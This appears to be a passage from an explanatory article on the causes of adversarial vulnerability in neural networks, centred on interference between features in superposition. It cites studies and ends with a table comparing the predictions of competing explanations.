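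More recent work looks for the cause in how networks represent features. A layer with n units can hold only n perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap. This works if the features are sparse, meaning each is zero for most inputs, because few features are then active at once to interfere with one another.

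For example, suppose each entry of the input activates one feature, and the network reads off the first feature by projecting the layer onto its direction. If a hundred other features each overlap with that direction by 0.1, the reading is

x₁ + 0.1·(x₂ + … + x₁₀₁)

One or two other features with a value of 1 add at most 0.2 to the reading, and a threshold of 0.3 removes this interference. But an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.1 can raise every entry at once. This increases the reading by 1.1, and interference accounts for 1 of that.

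*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes this mechanism and notes that the theory behind it, compressed sensing, guarantees accurate readings only under random conditions, not adversarial ones. These errors can also build up, because features wrongly activated in one layer become inputs to the next.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about many small weights uses the same arithmetic. The weights in this example are also the same as the mean-difference vector in the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, but the small weights arise for a different reason. In the earlier example, the weak features help to predict the label. Here, the other features carry no information about the first and affect its reading only because the layer has too few dimensions.

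*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using synthetic tasks that controlled the amount of superposition. Superposition alone was enough to make the models vulnerable, and the perturbations found by a standard attack matched those calculated from the overlaps between features. Models trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between models even when the data contain no fragile signal.

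The evidence from deep networks is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the deep-network analysis correlates attacks on the input with interference at the final layer. The analysis does not identify the features in the intermediate layers or apply the attack formula to them. The review also reports that an estimate of the number of features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability and fell under adversarial training. Superposition predicts this, but adversarial training could also reduce both the estimate and vulnerability for another reason.

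### Which predictions differ?

We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the transfer of adversarial examples between models, because similar linear weights, shared fragile patterns and similar overlaps would all produce it. The table lists predictions that distinguish the explanations better.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Networks are too linear | Robust networks are less linear near the data | Roth and colleagues measured the opposite on CIFAR-10 |
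| The first-order response is too large | Shrinking it on normal images gives robustness | Mostly true for smooth networks, while training failed with ReLU (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) |
| Overfitting tilts the boundary | Perturbations teach a new network nothing useful | False for standard attacks (Ilyas and colleagues), true for a specially built one (Nakkiran) |
| The data contain useful fragile patterns | Removing them makes standard training robust | Partly true under ℓ2 attacks (Ilyas and colleagues), with little benefit under ℓ∞ attacks (Li and colleagues) |
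| Features interfere inside the network | Attacks follow the overlaps between features | True in synthetic tasks (Stevinson and colleagues), supported only by correlations in deep networks |

The interference and fragile-pattern explanations also lead to different predictions about wider layers. If interference is the cause, giving the same features more dimensions should reduce vulnerability without changing the data or lowering accuracy. If the cause is a fragile pattern in the data, using that pattern still improves a wider network's accuracy, and resisting the attack means losing some of that improvement. A direct test in a deep network would first have to identify the learned features, then change how much they overlap while keeping the features themselves the same.
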